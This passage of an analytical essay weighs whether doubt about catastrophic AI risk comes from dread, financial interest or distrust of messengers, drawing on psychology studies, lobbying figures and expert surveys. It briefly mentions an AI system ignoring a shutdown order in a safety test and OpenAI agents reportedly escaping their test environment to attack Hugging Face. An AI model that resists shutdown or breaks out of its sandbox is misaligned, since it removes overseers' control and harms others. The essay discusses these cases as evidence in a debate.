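Yudkowsky has also suggested that people think about extinction differently from other disasters. The Spanish flu killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War about 60 million. Much larger death tolls, and especially the death of everyone, seem to him to enter a "separate magisterium", a realm of myth and prophecy where ordinary standards no longer apply. He describes people who would never hurt a child saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and people who would be horrified to learn that their own child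 had cancer calmly discussing human extinction, which would kill that child too.

He called this an anecdotal observation, and in 2008 he knew of no experiments on the psychology of existential risk. The closest evidence in his chapter is on scope neglect, in which people's concern grows much less than the size of the problem. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher in one version than in another, but people were willing to pay only about four times as much to remove it.

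These results support a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim. People who care little more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000 may also care little more about eight billion human deaths than about eight million. Their concern would flatten gradually, however, and the studies show no sign of a threshold beyond which people start to think differently. The studies also measured what people would pay, not what they thought would happen, so they can't explain low estimates of the risk.

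Yudkowsky's observation also conflicts with the charge of dread, because people who discuss extinction with perfect calm would have little fear to escape and so little motive to disbelieve. PauseAI has the same problem, since it attributes disbelief to the pain of accepting bad news but also says that superintelligent AI, unlike heights or large animals with sharp teeth, does not trigger people's instinctive fears. An accuser can reply that the calm is a defense against terror. But if agitation and calm both count as signs of hidden fear, no reaction could show that the fear is absent, and the accuser needs another way to detect it.

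### When fear makes people believe

Fear of a technology may also raise people's estimates of its dangers. In a study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes, participants received information about the risks or benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who learned that the risks were higher also thought the benefits were lower, though the information gave them no reason to, and those who learned that the benefits were lower thought the risks were higher. They seemed to judge both by a general good or bad feeling about the technology. If so, someone with a bad feeling about AI should find a catastrophe *more* likely.

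People could be skeptical of AI risk because they like the technology, without dreading the conclusion. Yudkowsky remembers that when he first thought about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the largest benefits, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He became worried only after working through the problem in detail. Before that, he liked AI and had not looked closely at its risks, rather than suppressing terror about them.

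People also differ in how fear affects their beliefs. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some were more accurate about the dangerous patterns than the safe ones. Each person's tendency in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their tendency in the other half, so these differences were not just noise. Some people adopt pessimistic beliefs to spare themselves disappointment, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Others enjoy stories about the end of the world. An accuser who knows only that someone is afraid therefore can't tell whether the fear has raised or lowered that person's estimate of the risk.

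Many people also give high estimates of extinction risk, including researchers in the AI Impacts surveys and the audience at the Harvard event, even though they are estimating their own chance of dying or losing all control over their future. Dread may have kept their estimates from being higher still, but the prospect is evidently not so unbearable that people in general refuse to believe in it. Some skeptics describe even their own low estimates as worryingly high, which would be odd if those estimates were meant to comfort them.

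### The same evidence with a worse ending

An experimenter could separate dread from reasoned doubt by giving two groups identical evidence, asking both to estimate the probability of the same event, and changing only what is at stake. Comparing a story about extinction with one about a power cut would not work, because killing everyone is harder than causing a power cut, and a sensible reader should find it less likely.

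Participants could read the first part of the records from a real safety test and estimate the chance that the AI system later ignored a shutdown order. The experimenter would know the outcome and could pay them for accuracy. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that a company plans to install the system in a bottling plant, and the rest would read that the company plans to install it in a laboratory that stores a virus capable of killing everyone. All participants would know that the test ended before the company chose the site, so the site could not be evidence about the result.

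People who doubted only because of the evidence should give the same estimates in both groups. If fear causes disbelief, the laboratory group should give lower estimates than the other group, and the gap should widen when the records are ambiguous. If fear causes belief, the laboratory group should give higher estimates. For fear to explain why skeptics and believers disagree, it would also have to lower skeptics' estimates more than believers'.

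The size of the gap would also matter. Suppose skeptics gave an average of 20% for the bottling plant and 12% for the laboratory. Dread would have lowered their estimates by two-fifths. If it lowered their estimates of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, a skeptic who says 1% would have said about 1.7% without dread.

The experimenter could then repeat the test and let participants decide whether to read the last page of the records. If more people in the laboratory group skipped it, but those who read it gave the same estimates as readers in the other group, dread would be making people avoid the evidence without making them disbelieve it.

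## Commercial and career incentives

A person's employer, shareholdings and research grants are often public, so the charge of self-interest is easier to check than the charges of dread or optimism, which concern feelings that are hard to observe. Some accusers say that companies deliberately spread doubt about catastrophic AI risk to avoid regulation, whatever their own leaders believe. Others say that skeptics are sincere, but came to doubt the danger because they would lose money or standing by believing in it.

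Neither form of the charge fits every kind of skeptic. A company that sells AI gains if people think powerful AI is coming and will be safe, but it would lose investors if they decided superintelligence was impossible.

### The tobacco strategy

In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued that companies could use skepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public for other purposes. His main example was the tobacco industry, which in the 1950s promoted the idea that the science on smoking and cancer was unresolved and that governments should not regulate cigarettes. The industry was addressing officials and the public, so it could succeed without persuading scientists. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain,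 global warming and the neurological effects of chemicals.

Baum thought the strategy could work even better for AI. The people who understand the technology best also build it, as if tobacco agronomists were in charge of cancer research. The dangerous machines don't exist yet, so nobody can settle the question by experiment. Many AI researchers were already skeptical for reasons unrelated to corporate money. Their field had lost funding in the 1970s after its early promises failed, and some of them may have played down superintelligence to avoid another disappointment.

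In 2018 he found only hints that anyone was doing this. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risk. He took no side on whether the skeptics were right.

People who make the tobacco comparison need strong proof, because they are accusing others of promoting doubts they don't hold or haven't tried to check. For older industries, the proof came from their own files. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write that ExxonMobil had compelling evidence of climate change in the late 1970s, including remarkably accurate temperature predictions, and chose not to disclose it.

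The closest evidence about AI companies comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations. If it is accurate, company leaders have toned down their warnings, which is less serious than denying a danger they believe in.

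### What the money has bought

AI companies now spend far more on politics than they did when Baum wrote. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a quarterly record for federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In their filings, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though Nvidia uses a different accounting method. Nvidia had spent $640,000 in all of 2024.

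PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI companies want to stop tougher regulation and influence the rules on data centers and model testing. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing that lists a bill does not show whether the company supported or opposed it.

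AI industry money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. These totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

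NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, while the Public First network says it spent more than $63 million. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary there in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The midterm figures are inconsistent with a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and is quoted in Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

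Some of the spending resembles a tobacco industry campaign. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". The reporter inferred the payments from tracking codes in the links. However, the articles' most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about China and chips.

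Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, has used similar themes. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports WIRED's finding that influencers received scripts praising American AI and warning about China. The group also boasted of 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to sign them up, or about a dollar each.

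Industry donors have clearly paid for hidden persuasion campaigns, but little of that messaging concerns whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A voter could believe all the claims about China in these campaigns and still put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. So there is good evidence that companies and investors pay to oppose regulation, but much weaker evidence that they pay to create doubt about catastrophic risk.

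Calls for more evidence are harder to classify, because both honest scientists and tobacco companies have made them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares current debates with a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from earlier ones. It criticizes a 2024 article in favor of science-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its request for evidence a stalling tactic. A better sign of stalling would be if its authors couldn't name a result that would persuade them to support regulation.

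### Sincere belief and a salary

Yampolskiy makes the second form of the charge by quoting the novelist Upton Sinclair, who wrote that "It is difficult to get a man to understand something" when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He says AI developers who accept that their product may be unsafe stand to lose things such as funding, prestige, stock options and future opportunities, and that any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest. That is probably true, but flagging a conflict does not measure how much it affects anyone's judgment.

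Medical researchers have measured the association between company sponsorship and study results. In 2012, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 papers that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Cochrane updated the review in 2017 with 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

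A risk ratio of 1.32 means that if 60 of 100 independent trials favor a drug, about 79 of 100 sponsored trials will. That difference is large enough to matter but smaller than many accusers imply. Even if sponsorship caused all of it, about three-quarters of the favorable sponsored trials would have been favorable anyway. Some of the difference may come from companies choosing to test drugs that are likely to work.

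The effect also varies by field. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found an association with positive results and six did not. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The study reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.15.

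Sponsorship may affect what researchers conclude more than what they measure. The 2012 review found that conclusions unsupported by the data could explain part of the gap, while the sponsored trials were otherwise no worse in quality. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in independent animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

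Honest researchers can also make choices that happen to suit an employer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (*p* below 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, but stricter corrections in studies of its possible harms to the 2020 US election. Each choice was defensible, but together they made benefits easier to find than harms. One of the election studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who had left the platform. The *p*-value was 0.015 before correction and the adjusted figure was 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. They would have reported one under the lenient threshold.

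A company can influence a debate without changing any researcher's mind by finding researchers who already hold convenient views, funding them and leaving them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Suppose 60 of 100 researchers worry about AI and 40 don't, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds ten of the unworried so that they can publish four each, the year's output will be 60 worried papers and 70 unworried ones. A reader would think most of the field was unworried, even though every author is sincere.

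The medical evidence applies only partly to AI. A drug trial has a defined outcome, while a forecast of catastrophe depends heavily on judgment, which leaves more room for bias. But a company gains directly from a favorable trial of its product, and it gains almost nothing when an employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% in a survey. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how funding affects even basic medical science, although the existing evidence "is not reassuring". The figure of 1.32 is therefore a rough guide to how strongly money can affect expert conclusions, and nobody has measured the equivalent for estimates of AI risk.

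### People with more and less at stake

The University College London survey found little difference between industry researchers and academics, but this is a weak test of self-interest because two groups with similar biases would also give similar answers. Many academics depend on company grants or hope for a job at a company, and Baum thought academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation.

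Superforecasters are generalist forecasters selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and few of them earn anything from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Not all of the experts worked for AI companies, and superforecasters could be wrong for reasons unrelated to money. But people with little or no stake in AI gave very low estimates, so a low estimate from someone with a stake doesn't need a financial explanation.

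Some company leaders support slowing AI development even though they stand to profit from it, which is a problem for the charge that commercial incentives produce skepticism. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported him, according to the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Some critics call such warnings marketing. If they are right, self-interest sometimes leads people to exaggerate the risk, so an accuser can't assume that it leads them to doubt it.

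The joint slowdown Amodei proposed would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too. His proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, but it is still hard to reconcile with the theory that people who profit from AI cannot see its dangers.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected calls for an industry-wide AI slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg was more moderate, saying that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as safety allows. He argued that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg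 says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, adds that he supported independent evaluators and said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety.

Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei about whether companies need an agreement to avoid an AI catastrophe, not about whether AI could cause one. His argument from liability has a weakness that can be seen without knowing who made it. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its value, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

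An accuser could still find a commercial motive for each man. Perhaps a company in the lead wants everyone to slow down, and a company that is behind wants to catch up. But if the accuser chooses the motive after hearing the opinion, self-interest can explain any opinion. To test the theory, the accuser would have to predict each chief executive's opinion from his company's market position before hearing it.

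OpenAI's employees have commercial interests too, but they have not always acted on them. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out amid strong protests from OpenAI's staff after the Bores race. Any who held OpenAI shares were objecting to a campaign for lighter regulation of their own industry. They may have disliked the fund's tactics or politics, so the protest doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

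### People who left

Departures from a company look like natural experiments because someone who leaves loses a salary but keeps the same knowledge, at least for a while. If the salary was causing the person's doubt about catastrophic AI risk, the doubt should fade after they leave.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. For years he had thought that machines more intelligent than people were decades away, but he changed his mind before he left. In a television interview that March, while still at Google, he said it was not inconceivable that AI would wipe out humanity. His job may have made him more guarded in public, but it did not prevent him from believing in the danger or mentioning it.

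While he worked at Meta, Yann LeCun called fears of an AI takeover preposterous and argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not lead to human-level intelligence. His view of language models was inconvenient at a company that was spending billions on them. He has also kept that view since leaving at the end of 2025, when it should have weakened if Meta's money had produced it. However, he left to start a company that pursues a different approach, so he now has a different financial interest.

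Coxon's resignation cost him more. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He told her he had been there for four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that shares vest after six. He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was concerned about what growing pressure might lead it to do.

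Giving up shares is good evidence that he was sincere, although any stake he kept in OpenAI would make this less clear. It is much weaker evidence that he was right. It also reveals little about skeptics, because he left out of fear. Money didn't sway him, but his case can't show whether it swayed the colleagues who stayed.

Selection effects weaken almost any departure as evidence that salaries bias AI company employees' judgment of risk. People who think AI is dangerous may refuse to join a company that builds it, or may join one that promises to be careful. Employees who become frightened are more likely to leave. A company could therefore end up with a staff unworried about AI risk even if salaries had never affected anyone's judgment. Frightened employees' departures are also more likely to make headlines, since reporters have little reason to interview a researcher who leaves for a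 bank and still thinks the risk is small.

A scientist who has dismissed a danger in dozens of interviews would be embarrassed to accept it, even after leaving his job. If he stays skeptical, he may have had good reasons all along, or he may be protecting his reputation. Layoffs would be a better test than resignations of whether money influences researchers' views, provided the company chose whom to dismiss without regard to those views. If dismissed researchers who had never spoken publicly about the risk became more worried than similar colleagues who stayed, money would be a likely explanation, though resentment of the company might be another.

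### How much to discount a denial

The medical figures can help an onlooker decide how much to trust a skeptic with a financial interest. Suppose the onlooker again starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high. An expert with no such interest would deny that the risk is high with probability 0.6 if it is low and 0.2 if it is high. Suppose also that a financial interest makes denial 1.32 times as likely when the risk is low, raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.79. How much the skeptic's denial should change the onlooker's estimate then depends on how the interest affects the probability of denial when the risk is high.

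| Effect of the interest | Chance of denial if risk is low | Chance of denial if risk is high | Likelihood ratio for low risk | Probability of high risk after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 8% |
| Makes denial 1.32 times as likely in both cases | 0.79 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 8% |
| Turns 48% of non-denials into denials in both cases | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Produces a denial every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20% |

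In the second row, the expert's interest doesn't change the denial's value as evidence, because it increases true and false denials in the same proportion. In the third row, it removes most of that value. The third row is probably more realistic, since a company gains most from a reassuring expert when the facts are bad. An onlooker who knows only that an interested expert has denied the risk should therefore lower their estimate slightly, from 20% to perhaps 16%.

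These discounts apply to the expert's word. If he also gives an argument, such as a reason to think people will be able to switch a dangerous system off, people with no stake in AI can check whether it holds up. His interest is a good reason to check more carefully, especially for evidence he may have left out, but it can't show that his denial is false, because a company has the same incentive to call its AI safe whether or not it is.

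## Rejecting the arguments because of who makes them

Skeptics also examine the motives of risk believers, and some openly give those motives as a reason for doubt. They describe the people who warn of catastrophe as odd, cultish, rich, self-interested or attached to a suspect philosophy. Risk believers reply that these skeptics are judging the people who make the arguments and ignoring the arguments themselves. Unlike the charge of hidden dread, this charge often requires no guessing about anyone's feelings, because the skeptic has put the reason in writing.

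### Robes, eugenics and marketing

In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He published the text as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), and people were still finding it a decade later through Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). He asks his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes who come to the door, announce that a UFO is on its way, and after an hour seem to have an irrefutable case. A listener could take what he calls the inside view and try to answer their arguments, or take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski thinks that belief in superintelligence, seen from the outside, is "Religion 2.0", with a god that people build themselves, four ways to live forever, a feeling that everyone must act now, and a need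 for money.

Cegłowski also gives eleven inside arguments, which address the case for AI risk itself. He says, for example, that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine able to discuss Shakespeare is unlikely to want only paper clips. He also says that intelligence belongs to whole civilizations, and that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. Readers can assess these claims without judging the people who worry about AI. One of the eleven supports the other side. He asks how people who can't build a secure webcam will give a self-improving machine a stable set of values, which is a reason to worry if such a machine is possible.

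The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to where the ideas came from. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven overlapping philosophies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with available resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their argument that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres add that the movement still has the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols. They mainly criticize the ambition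 to build artificial general intelligence, so someone who believes in the risk and wants nobody to build it could accept much of the paper.

Other critics say that talk of doom is advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of utopia are two forms of the same hype, since both make the product seem immensely powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics of the 2023 extinction statement made similar complaints and were more concerned about exploited labor, stolen data and energy use. If the warnings were advertising, they have had mixed results. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* says that AI founders now seem baffled when the public believes their warnings.

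The advertising theory can only explain warnings from people with something to sell. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter came out before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed, so the argument did not begin as marketing for them, though their marketing may explain why so many people have heard it.

### Testimony and argument

These complaints matter most for testimony, which is a claim that people accept on someone's word. If a man in robes says that a bridge is about to collapse, a driver has to decide how far to trust him. If he points to two snapped cables and the driver can see them, the robes no longer matter. *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes the general point that an author's standing adds little once a person knows the whole argument. In symbols,

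P(claim | argument, author) ≈ P(claim | argument)

This holds only to the extent that the person can check the argument's premises and steps. A commenter on the essay observes that people cite either authorities or arguments, depending on which favors them. A risk believer who opens with a list of famous signatories is relying on testimony, so they can hardly object when a skeptic asks about the signatories' interests.

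Cegłowski judges the speakers because he doesn't trust himself to judge what they say. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He cites Scott Alexander's essay on distrusting arguments that one can't check, but that policy also applies to persuasive skeptics such as Cegłowski, who says he told his comic version of the case for AI risk to "vaccinate" his listeners against it.

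The outside view also depends on choosing features that distinguish cults from genuine warnings. Urgency and fundraising don't distinguish them, because a campaign to repair a dam has both. Public unanimity would be better evidence of a cult, but people who believe in the risk disagree openly, as Grace did with Yudkowsky over fire alarms. Cegłowski asks what kind of person this belief turns someone into, but that is a question about the belief's effects, and a true belief can also make people insufferable.

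The critique of TESCREAL has more force against values than against forecasts. Some people put AI ahead of every other problem because they count trillions of possible future lives. A reader who rejects that way of counting rejects a premise of their argument and may reasonably give AI a lower priority. But rejecting the premise gives her no information about the probability of catastrophe, and there is a case for concern that counts only people alive now, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

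Researchers have tested a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In a 2025 study, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that people remained aware of present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to a University of Zurich summary by Huber. This answers the claim about ordinary readers, but a study of readers can't test Gebru and Torres's accusation that the people building AI are evading accountability.

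### When the author still matters

Many arguments about AI contain premises that almost nobody can check. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups' moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI risk. It found that one story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. The story begins with present problems such as lost jobs, then describes how OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ends with future catastrophe.

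A listener has to take the part about the attack on trust, so the sources matter. OpenAI might play down such an incident to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make its agents sound formidable. But the listener doesn't have to rely on OpenAI alone, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. When outsiders can't confirm a company's description of an unreleased model, as is often the case, a skeptic is right to discount it.

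A reader who checks every argument she hears can still go wrong if she hears only one side. Suppose there are twelve sound, independent arguments about AI risk. Six point toward danger and each double the odds that the risk is high, while the other six point toward safety and each halve those odds. If she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, hearing all twelve leaves her at 20%, but hearing only the six about danger takes her to 94%, even though none of them contains a mistake.

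Money can produce this imbalance without anyone being dishonest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over ten years wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, through grants and nonprofits, to persuade leading institutions that AI might threaten humanity's survival. People brought into the field by this money went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Advocates now pay for online videos too. All the videos on the advocacy group ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. If Cegłowski is right that AI-risk enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas, that would make the imbalance worse. The remedy is to look for the missing arguments, because discarding the ones already heard would still leave a partial sample.

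### How large a discount

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that a proposal is bad because Hitler favored it, an extreme case of judging an idea by its supporters. On their Bayesian account, the argument is strong if Hitler was much more likely to favor bad policies than good ones, and worthless if he was equally likely to favor either. In three experiments, people's ratings of the argument closely matched what Bayes' rule required, given either their own probabilities or frequencies the experimenters supplied. By the same reasoning, "effective altruists believe it" counts against a claim only if effective altruists believe false claims of that kind more readily than true ones.

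For testimony, the discount depends on the chance that the speaker is reliable. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, make expertise and trustworthiness the central considerations. An executive may know a great deal and have a motive to mislead, while an eccentric blogger may be honest and wrong. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, combine the source and the message in one formula. If *H* is the claim that the risk is high, then

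P(report | *H*) = P(report | *H*, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | *H*, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula with "not *H*" gives the probability of the report if the risk is low, and dividing one result by the other gives the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an onlooker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and an advocate then reports alarming evidence. An unreliable advocate would report it whether the risk is high or low. A reliable one would have an 80% chance of reporting moderate evidence if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low, and would report conclusive evidence only if the risk is high.

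| Chance that the advocate is reliable | Probability of high risk after a report of moderate evidence | Probability of high risk after a report of conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 42% | 71% |
| 60% | 30% | 38% |
| 30% | 24% | 26% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

Doubts about an advocate greatly reduce how far his word can raise an onlooker's estimate. If the onlooker starts at 20% and considers the advocate 60% reliable, even a report of conclusive proof raises the estimate only to 38%. But distrust alone can at most return the estimate to 20%, and the same is true of distrust in a biased skeptic's denials.

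A skeptic can also count the same doubt twice. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes how people revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. That is reasonable. In the 60% row, hearing the moderate report should lower the chance that the advocate is reliable to about 32%, since unreliable advocates make such reports more often. But the resulting 30% estimate of the risk already allows for this. A skeptic who then applies the 32% to the same report gets 24%, which is too low. Anyone who calls an advocate a crank only because the advocate believes in AI doom makes this mistake.

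### Who paid for the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers object to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which promote effective altruism, and some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. A survey collects testimony, so it is fair to ask who ran it. A funder who wanted alarming results could get them through the questions, the choice of people to ask, or who answered, and an outsider can examine all three.

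Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Readers who forget this assumption can overestimate the risk. For example, a researcher might see a 40% chance that such a machine will exist and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, which puts the risk from it at 4%. But the question behind the 5% headline was about "future AI advances" and made no such assumption. None of the other wordings Grace and her colleagues tried gave a lower median.

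Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that its question about extinction didn't specify how extinction would happen. That makes the answers hard to interpret, but a vague question could lower estimates as well as raise them, because some people won't believe in a disaster that nobody has described.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only 14% of the about 20,000 researchers invited replied, and half of those put the risk at 5% or more. The share of all those invited who hold that view could be anywhere from 7%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to 93%, if they would all have agreed. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and guessed that the survey attracted junior people with less email. A check for participation bias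 by Grace and her colleagues counts against that guess, though worried people may still have been keener to reply. Mitchell also pointed out that the survey left out the two main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might well have been more concerned about present harms.

None of these faults shows that the funding changed the result. The survey team also published findings that a funder who wanted to spread alarm would not have liked, such as the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people think. This is also her own testimony, but anyone can read the piece. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet ran its own survey of Nordic researchers and found them deeply divided too.

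Dietterich's most serious objection would apply no matter who paid for the survey. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is, though still useful evidence of what researchers say about it. The magazine's headline is also stronger than its article. To show that the survey *exaggerates* the risk, a critic would need a better estimate to compare it with, and nobody in the article offers one.

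### After Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the largest AI companies joined those warning of catastrophic AI risk. If skeptics had doubted the risk mainly because the people warning of it seemed like cranks, those who respected the newcomers should then have become less skeptical.

The AI Impacts surveys are a poor test of this. The mean estimate was about two points higher in December 2024 than in 2023, but different people answered, the figures may not cover the same wordings, and AI systems improved greatly between the surveys. Yann LeCun is a better test. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio and had good reason to take them seriously, but he remained a skeptic.

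The charge also fits poorly with the reasons the public gives, since distrust of the people making the arguments is not the main one. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the population agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of the dissenters, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. However, people don't always know or admit why they disagree.

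An experiment could isolate the messenger's effect by giving people the same warning under different names. Hahn and her colleagues did this with other topics. They asked 97 school students in South Wales to read short dialogues. In one, a man says a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated the argument as much more convincing when it came from *Science*, and citing fifty experiments rather than one also made a bigger difference when *Science* was the source. They were right to consider the source because they couldn't look up the experiments.

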